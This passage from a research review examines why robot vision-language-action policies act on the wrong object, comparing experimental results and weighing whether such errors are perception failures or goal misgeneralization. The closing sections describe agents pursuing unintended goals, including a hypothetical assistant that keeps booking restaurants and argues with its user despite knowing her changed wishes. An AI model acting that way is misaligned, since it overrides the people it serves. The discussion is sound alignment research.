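The policies also differed in how well they could act once they were in the right place. On a task to put a moka pot on a plate with ReGuide, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in only two each, mostly because they couldn't grasp the pot, a separate problem that became visible once the referent was corrected.

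On a real arm, ReGuide raised the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on new combinations and unfamiliar objects from 15 of 100 trials to 90. In the 20 trials that involved pushing an object towards a new destination, successes rose from 0 to 20. But ReGuide's own program drives the gripper along the line of the push, so those successes are weak evidence of the policy's skill. In the other 80 trials, which required picking up and placing, successes rose from 15 to 70.

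### How much of the gain came from correcting the referent

ReGuide brings the gripper to the right object, corrects the gripper's angle, intervenes when the policy stalls, limits how far the arm can stray during the grasp, and sometimes completes the release. Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced some of this help in further tests with $\pi_{0.5}$, using the same 800 starting positions.

| Condition | Success on altered tasks |
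|---|---|
| Policy alone | 39.0% |
| Gripper moved once to a point above the object and once to a point above the destination | 68.5% |
| ReGuide without help after it returns control | 84.6% |
| Full ReGuide | 94.5% |
| Full ReGuide, but the arm then descends and closes by a fixed rule | 38.1% |
| Full ReGuide, but the arm then holds still | 28.0% |

Moving the gripper above the right places recovered 29.5 of the 55.5 points. Much of the rest came from a better starting position for the grasp and from help during the movement.

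The last two rows show whether the policy still contributed anything. When ReGuide returned control before the grasp, the robot succeeded in 96% of trials with the policy's own movements, 10% with the fixed rule and none with the arm held still, so the policy's grasping skill was essential. Placing depended much less on the policy. When ReGuide first returned control after the grasp, the robot succeeded in 79% of trials even with the arm held still, because ReGuide continued to transport the object and help release it.

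In a cleaner test, the only help was to move the gripper to its starting position near the requested object before returning control to $\pi_{0.5}$. Over 400 trials with a changed object or scene, successful grasps rose from 258 to 383 and completed tasks from 136 to 266. On familiar tasks, where the policy hardly needed the correction, the correction reduced completions from 397 to 343 of 400.

One task in this test, putting alphabet soup in a basket in an unfamiliar kitchen scene, resembles the example with the faulty detector and planner. Without correction, the robot never grasped the soup. With only the first correction, it grasped the soup in all 50 trials but never got it into the basket. With full ReGuide, which also corrects the route to the destination, it completed the task in 49 of 50 trials. An experimenter who tested only the first correction and counted only finished tasks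 would have concluded that the correction didn't help.

### What an outside correction leaves open

ReGuide's results show that $\pi_{0.5}$ had usable skills that it often failed to apply to the right object, but they don't show that it failed to see the object. The grounding module takes over interpreting the request, finding the object and choosing it as the target, and the program then moves the arm there, so a fault at any of these steps could disappear after the correction.

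The gains have at least three possible explanations. The policy may not have recognised the soup can. It may have recognised the can while the direct pathway from words to actions sent the arm elsewhere, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found in position swaps. Or it may have been doing the scene's usual task without looking for the soup. In all three cases, moving the gripper to the soup puts the can in front of the wrist camera, and the policy may then grasp whatever is there.

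Moving the gripper to a wrong object without changing the instruction would help test this. If $\pi_{0.5}$ grasped that object just as readily, its success after a correction would not be evidence that it could match the words to the right object. If it left that object and went to the soup instead, it must have been able to match the name to the can, at least from close up.

Another approach is to give the policy the missing information but leave it to move the arm. *In-Context VLA* (2026) uses a tool to find the object and the gripper in the current image and passes their positions to the policy. Control errors, such as catching an object on the edge of a compartment, made up 69.4% of the remaining failures. The paper attributes this high share to a large reduction in grounding and perception errors. This suggests the policy can use an object's position when it receives one, although the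 system also had extra training.

The gains may also be smaller for policies with more varied training, because the simulated policies were trained on LIBERO and the real arm's policy on 250 demonstrations of five fixed tasks.

### Robots with one model to reason and another to act

In many recent robots, a reasoning model interprets the request and decides what to do next, and a second network or a planner carries out each step. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compared two reasoning models in such a system, the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Both sent written instructions to the same VLA.

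| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, or wrong instruction to the VLA | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The number of failures recorded against the VLA also fell, although the VLA was the same. The better reasoning model may have given it clearer instructions or easier steps. Some of the VLA failures in the first column may therefore have started with the reasoning model.

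The table doesn't count wrong-object errors separately, and they could appear in two of its rows. If the user wants the red cup and the reasoning model's instruction names the blue one, the failure belongs in the first row. If the instruction names the red cup but the VLA goes to the blue one, it belongs in the third. The reasoning model passes its instruction to the VLA in words, so the VLA has to ground it again and can take the same shortcuts as a VLA that works alone. To separate the two errors, an experimenter would need to record which object each instruction named and which object the gripper touched first.

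TiPToP avoids the second grounding because its vision-language model passes on a box around the object instead of a phrase. Shen and colleagues compared it with a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ fine-tuned on 350 hours of varied demonstrations from DROID. On simple scenes without distractors, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 27 of 40 trials and TiPToP in 22. With distractors, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 12 of 45 and TiPToP in 27. With descriptions such as "the largest toy", $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 10 of 40 and TiPToP in 26.

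This pattern suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ had particular trouble choosing the object, and narrow fine-tuning is a less likely explanation here than on LIBERO. But the counts measure task completion, and the two systems differ in almost every other respect. Shen and colleagues also found exceptions. With distractors present, $\pi_{0.5}$ put red cubes on a plate in all five trials, while TiPToP succeeded in one because it follows a fixed plan and can't retry a failed grasp.

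Zhang and colleagues tested a two-level system called Harness VLA, in which GPT-5.5 plans the task and uses $\pi_{0.5}$ for movements that involve contact. On the 16 altered LIBERO tasks, with one trial each, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on four by itself, ten under Harness VLA and 15 with ReGuide. The last two results aren't directly comparable because ReGuide had the true object positions, while Harness VLA had to find them with its own cameras.

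The reasoning model itself can also choose the wrong object. In *AgentVQA* (2026), 65% of the errors that Gemini 3.1 Pro made on robotics questions involved confusion about spatial relations. Gemini did much of the sorting of errors into categories, and people checked a sample. *NarrativeFlow* (2026) describes a model that generates a robot's motion from an instruction and an image. When told to place a spatula just behind an eggplant, the model generated a motion that grasped the eggplant. An engineer could find this error by inspecting the generated motion before the robot moved.

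Some wrong-referent errors occur even in text-only tests. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) asked four language models to choose objects from a written list under combined conditions, such as selecting exactly two objects while excluding a third. Three of the models chose wrongly on some combinations even though they had handled each condition correctly by itself. Because the objects had labels such as "object_2" and the answers were text, neither vision nor movement could have caused these mistakes.

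## Whether a wrong referent is a perception failure or a goal failure

If a modular robot is asked for a red cup and its log shows that the detector labelled a blue cup "red cup", the error is a perception failure. When an end-to-end policy goes to the blue cup, it may have misidentified the cup, or it may have learned to pursue something other than what the user asked for. The standard definitions of goal misgeneralization do little to separate these explanations.

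### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. Either it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, or it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that isn't optimizing anything. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is an average over all the candidates:

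$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in a small grid. One policy walked to the goal's old square after the goal had moved, and they calculated a probability above 0.999 that it was an agent. Another had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere, and its probability was about 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it is of little direct use for a robot with cameras.

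Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more loosely, so that it covers any learning system. A model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a few examples, makes it do the task well there. Its behavior is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, that behavior can be viewed as performing some task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behavior fits a different task. The model need not represent a goal internally or "desire" anything.

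The two definitions differ on agents that could not have done what the designer wanted. In about half the levels of the original yellow-line maze, the red line vanished when the game shrank the image. If the designer wanted the agent to go to lines, going to the gem in those levels meets Langosco and colleagues' definition but probably not Shah and colleagues', because a small amount of tuning could not send an agent straight to an object missing from its image.

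Neither definition accounts for what the agent takes an object to be. Langosco and colleagues' reward functions apply to the actual state of the environment, so if an agent consistently mistakes balls for keys, the best-fitting reward function is one that rewards reaching balls. Both groups count damaged perception as a capability failure, but the damage in their examples is general. Shah and colleagues use an upside-down view, and the slides by Langosco and colleagues use a change of contrast. A perceptual fault that leaves the agent moving purposefully to the wrong object is harder to classify.

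### When the instruction sets the reward

For an agent that takes instructions, the intended reward has to depend on the instruction $\ell$ as well as the trajectory:

$$R(\tau,\ell)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau \text{ ends at the object that } \ell \text{ names}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a room has a red key on the left and a blue key on the right. Told to reach the red key, the agent goes right. Let $b(k\mid o)$ be the agent's confidence that object $o$ is of kind $k$, and $U_\ell(k)$ the value it places on reaching that kind of object under instruction $\ell$. It goes to the object with the higher expected value,

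$$V_\ell(o)=\sum_k b(k\mid o)\,U_\ell(k).$$

Two quite different agents then behave identically:

| Description | Value of red key, blue key | Confidence that the left and right objects are the red key | $V$(left) | $V$(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right goal, false identification | 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Another goal, accurate perception | 0.1, 0.9 | 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Because the expected values match, even the agent's hesitation on the way would be the same under both descriptions. This one trajectory therefore can't support one description over the other, however carefully an experimenter films it.

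A second instruction, to reach the blue key in the same room, can distinguish a perception failure from a goal failure. If the agent follows instructions but confuses the keys, it now values only the blue key, with expected values of $1-0.1=0.9$ for the left object and $1-0.9=0.1$ for the right. It should go left and be wrong again. If the agent with the other goal ignores the instruction, it goes right and happens to be correct. So an agent that goes right both times isn't merely confusing the two keys, and its success with "blue key" is evidence about why it failed with "red key".

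The argument assumes that the agent identifies each object as one of the two keys, and that its perception doesn't change with the instruction. An agent that doesn't recognise the left object as a key might also go to the object on the right both times.

### What the coin agent could tell

CoinRun, the game with the coin at the end of the level, is the usual example of an agent learning the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for instance, describes the agent as having learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". But Langosco and colleagues themselves remark that such an agent might not recognise a coin elsewhere, and their experiments don't rule out this kind of perception failure.

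The critic, a part of the agent's network, estimates future reward. On 950 images, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but showing a coin made no discernible difference. This result is equally consistent with an agent that detects coins but doesn't value them and one that doesn't detect them. When the researchers let the agent walk through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the agent's movement better than "go to the wall", and the critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

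The coin seems to have had some effect on the agent. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it and could only hit it by accident. The real agent missed less often, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misses, but those levels could have taught the agent to recognise coins in new places, to value them, or both. CoinRun has no instructions, so an experimenter can't ask the agent for something else and see what changes.

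### The argument for a perception failure

People who blame perception can argue as follows:

1. The goal of an instructed agent is whatever the instruction names.
2. The instruction named the red key.
3. An agent that moves competently goes to what it takes to be its goal.
4. The agent moved competently and went to the red ball.
5. Therefore it took the ball for the red key.

The philosopher J. L. Austin tells a relevant story in *A Plea for Excuses*. Your donkey and mine graze in the same field. I decide to shoot mine, take aim and fire, then find that the dead donkey is yours. In a second version, I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire and yours falls. Austin leaves the reader to decide whether I shot your donkey by mistake or by accident. The usual answer is by mistake in the first version and by accident in the second. Rudrum (2013), in *Shooting a donkey*, doubts that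 the distinction always holds, but it is clear enough here. In the first version, I hit the donkey I aimed at, but I meant to shoot my own, so an observer who inferred from my good aim that I wanted to kill yours would be wrong.

Premise 1 is the weak point because it describes what the designer wanted and may be false of the trained network. OpenVLA-OFT usually succeeded on LIBERO with no instruction at all, so in those trials the instruction can't have supplied its goal. The premise is much more plausible for $\pi_{0.5}$ after training on randomised scenes, because it then almost always followed instructions about familiar objects. When that policy grasped an unfamiliar object of the right colour or shape, misidentification was a reasonable explanation. Premise 1 therefore needs to be established for each agent, by varying which familiar object the instruction names.

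Another objection concerns the word "took" in premise 3. In *Problems in the Explanation of Action*, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagines monkeys that give a certain cry when there is danger, and sometimes when there is none. He argues that a cry when there is no danger is an error only if the monkey believes there is danger. Otherwise the monkey has just responded to something that usually accompanies danger. A robot that closes its gripper on the ball may likewise have responded to a colour that usually accompanied the words "red key".

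One could reply that no beliefs are needed, only an internal signal that stands for red keys and that the ball set off by mistake. This reply has to explain why the signal stands for red keys alone, and philosophers have long had trouble with that kind of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the difficulty to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If dogs usually set off a mental symbol, and a fox in poor light sometimes does too, why does the symbol mean "dog" and not "dog or fox"? The fox is a mistake only if the symbol means "dog". Likewise, if the robot's signal means "red key or red ball", the robot perceived the ball accurately and acted on a category that the user didn't have in mind.

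The proposed solutions lead to different conclusions about the robot. In one, only normal conditions fix the signal's meaning. If training counts as normal and the only red things there were keys, the signal could mean "red key", but "red thing" would fit just as well. In Fodor's own solution, the symbol means "dog" if foxes set it off only because dogs do, and dogs would set it off even if foxes did not. In the robot, though, the key and the ball may both set off the signal because they are red, with neither link depending on the other. That favours "red thing", so there was no misidentification.

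According to the encyclopedia, philosophers don't agree on any of these solutions. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that any existing naturalistic account can determine meanings so precisely. English does determine which object the user's words refer to, so the robot was wrong to go to the ball, but that doesn't tell us whether the error was in its perception.

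### The argument for a goal failure

The opposing argument follows Shah and colleagues' definition:

1. A goal is any task that an agent's behavior performs well in a given situation.
2. In the new situation, the agent's behavior performs some unintended task well, such as reaching red things.
3. The agent was capable of the intended task.
4. Therefore its goal misgeneralized.

This avoids the question of what an internal signal means, and there is evidence for premise 3. One real robot did much better on new tasks after only two demonstrations of each. But those demonstrations may also have taught the robot what "left cup" refers to. A definition based on quick tuning will classify some ignorance of words as a wrong goal if brief tuning corrects it.

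Austin's donkey is a counterexample to premise 1 in the ordinary sense of "goal", because I performed the task of shooting your donkey well, though it wasn't my goal. Shah and colleagues can accept this, since they use the word for a pattern in behavior. They could add that I would have lowered the gun if I had got a better look, whereas their agent that followed a partner through coloured spheres kept going. Its input included the reward it had just received, and therefore the penalties for following the wrong partner, yet it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. But a reward in the input is evidence for the agent only if training has taught the network to use it that way, and training had mostly rewarded it for following.

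The problem with premise 2 is that several tasks usually fit the behavior. Langosco and colleagues considered both "move right" and "go to a tall wall", and say that showing one plausible substitute goal exists is enough for their purposes. That may be enough to classify a failure afterwards, but it isn't enough to predict the next one. For example, many maze agents that had seemed to prefer yellow things went to a green line. In position swaps, $\pi_{0.5}$ usually went to the old place but sometimes to the moved object, so no single destination describes its behavior well.

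### The argument that it depends on the description

A third position treats the choice between goal and perception as partly a matter of how we describe the agent:

1. Behavior is evidence about a combination of goal and identification, never about one alone.
2. A network may have no separate part for each.
3. If neither the behavior nor the mechanism favours one description, nothing else could make it the true one.
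4. Therefore some wrong reaches have no single correct description.

The room with two keys illustrates premise 1. Davidson defends a general version of it in *Mental Events*. He argues that we can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time from local signs, because each belief makes sense only alongside the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions. Several overall theories may fit a person acceptably, and there may be no objective grounds for choosing between them. He compares this to temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, where Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same facts.

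The comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit fails for the two keys because the two descriptions of the agent give different predictions as soon as someone asks for the blue key, while the two scales always give the same prediction about a thermometer. On this view, Davidson's holism is a reason to observe more behavior before choosing between the descriptions. Premise 3 is also open to doubt. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* objects that nothing Davidson says about interpreting people supports the view of the mind he starts from.

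Premise 2 has better support from evidence inside the robots' networks. In position swaps, one pathway in $\pi_{0.5}$ linked the name to the moved object while another steered the arm towards the object's old place. The network had located the object in many of the trials it failed, so "it didn't see the object" describes those failures poorly. "Its goal was the old place" is not much better, because part of the network was steering towards the correct place.

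Austin describes a human failure of this kind. He says that between receiving information and making a plan, there is a stage of appreciating the situation. A general can have excellent intelligence and excellent principles and still choose a disastrous plan, because he never put the facts into a form he could apply the principles to. $\pi_{0.5}$'s error seems to occur at that stage, although the evidence comes only from simulated scenes and versions of the policy fine-tuned on narrow demonstrations.

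Both faults can occur together. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, which needed keys. It had trained where keys were scarce, and when they were plentiful it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the ones it already had. It had apparently learned to pursue keys and then mistaken a picture of a key for one it could collect.

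Austin warns against demanding one label in such cases. He quotes the 1874 trial of an asylum attendant named Finney, who meant to prepare a clean bath. A colleague's question distracted him, and he turned on the hot tap while a patient was still in the tub. The patient died. Finney said he had made a mistake in the tap, and his lawyer said the death was an accident. Austin says that if a mistake results in an accident, it is no use asking which of the two "it" was.

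### Tests that could separate the readings

The description matters less if experimenters can find out what would change the robot's behavior. Four tests would help.

The simplest test is to ask the agent which object is the red key. If it points to the key and then drives to the ball, something went wrong after identification. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because robot training can destroy a model's ability to answer questions while leaving its perception intact. Lian and colleagues' ordinary policy produced gibberish in conversation but could still control a robot arm.

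A second test corrects the agent's perception and checks whether the agent then acts on the right object. The correction must not also tell the agent where to go. An experimenter could write the correct name beside every object in the camera image, after checking that the policy can use such labels. Marking only the red key would both identify it and tell the agent to choose it, as ReGuide's corrections did.

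The agent could also get better evidence on the way. Someone who has confused two donkeys should stop on seeing the animal up close, and an arm with a camera on its wrist gets a close view of whatever it approaches. But a policy trained by imitation may have had no demonstrations of turning back. It might fail this test because it never learned to do so, so the experimenter should first check that it can change direction when its target moves.

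Finally, one can vary the instruction. An agent that confuses a red key with a red ball should make errors when the instruction names either object, but not when it names the blue box. If the agent instead has a habit tied to the room, it goes to the same place whatever the instruction.

In an example from text, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression containing them. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked what 6 was, then answered 8. Shah and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ask at least one question before answering. Gopher might instead have mistaken 6 for an unknown, much as a robot might mistake a ball for a key. But given "−1 + g", it asked only about g. If it generally confused numbers with unknowns, it would have asked about the 1 as well, so Shah and colleagues'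 explanation is better.

### How the earlier cases do on these tests

| Case | Names the right object when asked? | Does correcting perception correct the action? | Changes course on better evidence? | Same error across instructions? | Best-supported reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin agent | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No instructions | Open |
| Yellow-line maze agents | Not measured | Often not: most still chose the gem over a clearly visible red line | Not measured | No instructions | Perception in some agents, open in others |
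| Room agents told "not a box" | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Yes: 60% wrong on new words after training on six | Misread instruction |
| First gSCAN network, red squares | Not measured | No: it had exact colours and shapes | Not measured | No: mainly certain combinations | Failure to combine words, not vision |
| RoboFollow, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Rarely: 3 of 20 questions correct | Not measured directly; a better vision-language model didn't help | Not measured | Not measured | Not vision alone |
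| Object search with SigLIP | First choice correct in 46% of searches | Better matching raised this to 78%; no robot moved | Not measured | Varies by attribute; worst for materials | Perception |
| LIBERO instruction swaps | Not measured; probes recovered the name | Not measured | Not measured | Yes: habitual object in 87% to 98% of trials | Goal, in the sense of a habit |
| LIBERO position swaps, $\pi_{0.5}$ | Not measured; attention often found the object | Partly: strengthening the link to the object raised reaches from 22% to 53% | No: it went to a substitute in 9 of 9 trials | Varies: some objects always reached, others never | Conflict between pathways; perception for some sauces |
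| OK-Robot's map | Wrong object in 9% of trials | Not measured; tidier rooms reduced failures | A person checked the map's answers first | Depends on wording and look-alikes | Perception |

A wrong referent is easiest to attribute to perception in systems where a separate component chooses the object. If the robot drives to whatever best matches the phrase, a bad match is enough to explain a wrong reach. The failures under instruction swaps can reasonably be called goal failures, because the policies kept going to one object when given many different names, all familiar from training. This conclusion is tentative because some of those objects may have shared a training position, and it applies only to policies fine-tuned on scenes with one task each.

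A probe would be a sensible first test for the two cases without instructions. If the coin agent's network encoded the position of a coin placed in the middle of a level, failure to perceive the coin would no longer be a good explanation. If it didn't, claims about the agent's goal would need much stronger evidence.

### Which remedy works and what harm to expect

A perceptual fault calls for a better encoder or detector, a closer look, or more examples of the objects the robot confuses. These remedies should help $\pi_{0.5}$ tell barbecue sauce from tomato sauce, but they should do little for a policy that always takes the ketchup. That policy needs training data that pairs similar scenes with different instructions, or the same instruction with different layouts.

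Improving the wrong part of an agent can even make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one to predict the results of its actions and one to judge those results. Better predictions normally reduce incompetent behavior, but if the judgements are biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, a robot that tends to wrongly fetch the ketchup would do so more reliably if its grasp improved.

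Varied demonstrations are a safer choice when the cause is unknown, because they can repair both faults. A person who picks up the milk in a scene where the instruction was usually to pick up the ketchup shows the network what "milk" refers to and that the word matters. So if a robot improves after such training, the improvement doesn't show which fault it had.

Some planning methods also address both capability failures and goal failures. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Better estimates reduce capability failures, because judging a target requires knowing what one can do, and goal failures, because the agent rejects more bad targets. But this catches only targets the agent can't reach, and the wrong key is usually as easy to reach as the right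 one.

For that case, Shah and colleagues have a more promising suggestion, which is to keep several rules that fit the training data and ask a person when the rules disagree. A robot that had kept both "red things" and "red keys" as possible meanings would stop when it encountered a red ball and ask which object the user meant. It could do this without determining whether the ambiguity was in its perception or its goal. But it might ask constantly if it acted only when every rule agreed.

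Langosco and colleagues expect goal failures to be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only has accidents. A wrong referent doesn't fit this division neatly. A robot that mistakes bleach for vinegar has a perceptual fault but may still pour the bleach skillfully. The harm from a single wrong reach depends on the object and on how competently the robot handles it, just as the harm to Finney's patient was the same whichever word the court used.

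The distinction between a perception failure and a goal failure matters more over many reaches. Perception errors should cluster around similar-looking objects and become rarer as cameras and encoders improve, while a wrong goal would persist through those improvements. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a badly wrong goal often comes with failures of capability, so people are unlikely to deploy the system. That safeguard depends on testing that reveals the failures. A developer who tested OpenVLA-OFT only on standard LIBERO would have no reason to hold it back.

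Shah and colleagues' most worrying examples involve a system that has learned what people want but does something else. They imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings. It keeps booking them, and argues with her, although it has learned that she would now prefer a video call. The robot equivalent would be a policy that reliably points out the red key when asked but still goes to the ball. RoboFollow comes closest to testing this. Its policy often pursued the wrong object, although it was built on a model that could answer questions about the scene. But the researchers apparently questioned the model before its robot training, so the finished policy may no longer have been able to answer.
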